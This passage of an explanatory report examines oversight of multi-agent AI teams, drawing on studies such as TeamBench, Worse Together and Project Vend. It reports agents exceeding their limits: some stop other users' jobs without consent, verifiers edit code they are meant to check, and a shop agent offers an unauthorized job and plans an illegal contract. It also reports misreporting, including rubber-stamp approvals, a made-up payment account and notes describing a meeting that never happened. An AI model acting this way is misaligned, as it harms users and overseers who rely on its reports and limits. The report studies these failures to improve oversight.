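A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat, but not reliably. Review was no more reliable, whether the coders had their own reviewers, reviewed one another or sent everything to the coordinating agent. A reviewer who sees only one module can be right to approve it even if the complete program misses half the cases. That doesn't explain why safety reviews also failed, since those reviewers had instructions to consider the whole system.

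Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the system's safety didn't reliably work either. Perhaps eight agents with the same duty can still each leave it to the others. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that somebody must both know the overall goal and have the authority to pursue it, which is close to what meaningful oversight requires of a person.

Teams of AI agents also wrote consulting proposals, some for dubious clients such as a predatory lender. With Opus 4.1, teams scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's. Without an ethics lead, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work.

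### One agent for everyone or one for each person

The sepsis agents all worked for the same client, but agents that share a calendar or a budget may work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served all the users. The table gives the results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message one another.

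| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: shared agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: shared agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers with a common release deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent patients at a fully booked clinic | Patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

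In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for which one user had made a special request. The shared agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some teams failed because few agents did anything. As the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. In clinic scenarios where information about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams missed some patients. For 80 percent of those patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end but still didn't book the patient in time.

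The personal assistants had trouble passing on information. The special request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but that agent had the request in view when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 percent. In Deming's terms, much of the traded work melted after it arrived. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent read its messages. With Opus 5, the agents honored the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent without the rule.

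Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made almost no difference. But in the computing setting, teams with a lead told to maximize the value of finished work did better than leaderless teams at every size, and with four or eight users they also did better than the shared agent. A lead seems to help when nobody is setting priorities, but to do little about unread messages.

These comparisons favor an agent that knows what everyone wants, but such an agent may not be possible when users compete or want to keep their plans private. The total score also doesn't show what happens to individual users. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with such interference usually had higher total scores. A user whose job was stopped would have good reason to object, but might never learn which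 agent stopped it.

### A checker that approves failing work

A company could have a separate agent check work that no person has time to read. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how good such checkers are. In its teams, a Planner reads the full requirements but can't touch the code. An Executor writes the code from a short brief and whatever the Planner passes on. A Verifier compares the Executor's evidence with the requirements and approves or rejects the result. The operating system enforces these limits, and a fixed script grades the final product, so the Verifier's verdict can be compared with the script's grade.

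Verifiers approved 49 percent of the failing work on which they gave a verdict. They often gave no verdict, and if that counts as withholding approval, they approved 22 percent of all failing work. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, and others just repeated the Executor's claim that the work was complete. Verifiers rejected fewer than 19 percent of sound submissions.

The value of an approval also depends on how good the work was to begin with. If a share *p* of submissions is sound, and the Verifier rejects a share *r* of the sound ones and approves a share *a* of the faulty ones, the chance that an approved submission is sound is

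*p*(1 − *r*)/[*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

With *p* at 0.2, roughly the pass rate of the teams in this test, *r* at 0.19 and *a* at 0.49, the share of approved work that is correct is 29 percent. A person who received only approved work would still receive mostly faulty work. The three models in this test were small and far less capable than the best current models, and the tasks were hard for them.

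Whether a team is better off with a Verifier depends on the model. With Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the Verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points, but that model approved 77 percent of failing work, the worst rate of the three models. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyzed TeamBench runs from six models on 28 tasks and found that pass rates instead fell by 11 to 12 points without the Verifier. The two analyses also used different tasks and measures, so they don't contradict each other.

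Instructions alone don't keep a checking agent independent. When Kim and colleagues assigned agents their roles only through prompts, Verifiers tried to edit the Executor's code 3.6 times as often as when the operating system enforced the limits on each role. A Verifier that rewrites the code ends up approving its own work. Pass rates were about the same in both setups, so a company that looked only at results wouldn't notice the problem.

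Kim and colleagues also ran a small study with 18 people in 40 sessions. One person worked with AI agents and gave the final verdict in 17 sessions, three people filled the three roles in 11, and one person worked alone in 12. The sessions with AI agents lasted a median of three minutes, and the person approved the work in 16 of them. Only four of the 17 results passed every check when the researchers regraded them, so people approved at least 12 of the 13 that failed. The three-person teams took a median of 26 minutes and communicated much more. Their Verifiers approved every result, but none passed every check.

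This pilot can't show whether people or AI agents are better checkers. The second grading couldn't fully reproduce one of the tests, so some of the failures may not be real, and many of the results were nearly complete. The human teams mostly had hard tasks. The study's rules exclude sessions shorter than five minutes from comparisons of results, which removes at least nine of the 17 sessions with AI. Still, the quick approvals resemble those of the Claude Code users who accepted nearly every request.

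### Shops run by AI

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs let a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge at its request. Claudius lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

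Later that year, Anthropic put an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash in charge of Claudius. According to *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on this second phase, discounts fell by about 80 percent. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Anthropic found it more useful to make Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

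Claudius couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person could stop each purchase. People also stepped in at other times, as they did at a later shop, Andon Market.

| What the AI did | Who stepped in | What they knew | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price | An Anthropic employee | A 1958 US law bans such contracts | Before the deal |
| Offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour | Another employee | Claudius had no authority to hire, and the pay was below the legal minimum | During the negotiation |
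| Announced that an employee had become chief executive | The project's overseers | They had already chosen Seymour for the role | After the announcement |
| Failed to enforce its own attendance policy at Andon Market | Andon Labs | The policy existed, and a worker kept arriving late | After months |

Having a second AI as manager didn't prevent the mistake, because Seymour had approved the onion contract. An employee caught the problem because they happened to know an obscure law. Anthropic's staff were also looking for ways to trip up the agents, and an ordinary company can't count on its employees to do that.

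Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026, run by an agent called Luna, which had a budget of $100,000 and hired the staff. People greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs' businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. It also reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the businesses as having no human "decision-makers".

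The shop's first dismissal suggests that Andon Labs had much of the real authority over the staff, as well as formal authority as their legal employer. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported the dismissal that August. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (The Next Web, 2026), the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the AI manager, had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal only after this prompt, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said the lab would step in if a decision were illegal or unethical.

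The shop's staff had much less power. When two visitors tried to buy mugs in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take their money because nobody had authorized it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent based on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café spent more than $16,000 and took in $5,700 in about a month. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. The baristas, who took instructions from the agent over Slack, presumably knew what the kitchen needed and could have used that knowledge if they had had the right to cancel orders.

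### Overseeing a team through its summary

Andon Labs watches its shops closely to study how they fail, but a manager running several teams of agents may have time to read only each coordinating agent's reports. Those reports aren't independent information, and they can leave out an error for two different reasons.

The agent may misreport what happened. Claudius's internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, and an owner who relied on those notes would have believed it happened. Alternatively, all the agents may be unaware of the error. If none of the sepsis agents tests the complete program, the coordinating agent can write an honest summary that doesn't mention the missed cases. Making agents more honest would help only with misreporting.

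Suppose the summary mentions a share *m* of the errors, and the manager catches a share *s* of those. The manager also inspects a share *k* of the work directly and finds a share *t* of the unmentioned errors there. The error detection rate is then

*ms* + (1 − *m*)*kt*

If the summary mentions half the errors and the manager notices 90 percent of those, the manager catches 45 percent of all errors. Also inspecting a tenth of the work, and finding 80 percent of the errors there, raises the total only to 49 percent. These spot checks are useful mainly because they show how much the summary leaves out, which the manager can't learn from the summary itself.

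People overseeing these teams can seldom read everything. A team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) when it runs 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios once each, or 46 million per scenario, though much of this is probably the same text read repeatedly.

Testing the finished product is often more practical. A hospital could run the sepsis program on 100 of its own past patients and count the missed cases without reading any code or trusting any agent's account. A shop's owner can check the bank balance. But neither check would have caught the onion contract, which could have made money and still been illegal. Somebody who knew the law had to see the plan before the agents carried it out.

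*Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing people more of the agents' discussion. Its data analysis system has a feed like a social network's, where agents post findings, link them to evidence and dispute one another's claims. A person can trace a claim to its source, or steer the work with likes and replies. In a qualitative user study, people felt that they were collaborating with the agents and still had control of the analysis, but such a study can't measure how often people detect errors. The feed also contains only what the agents post, so a person using it to oversee the sepsis team would still have to notice that no agent had posted a test of the complete program.
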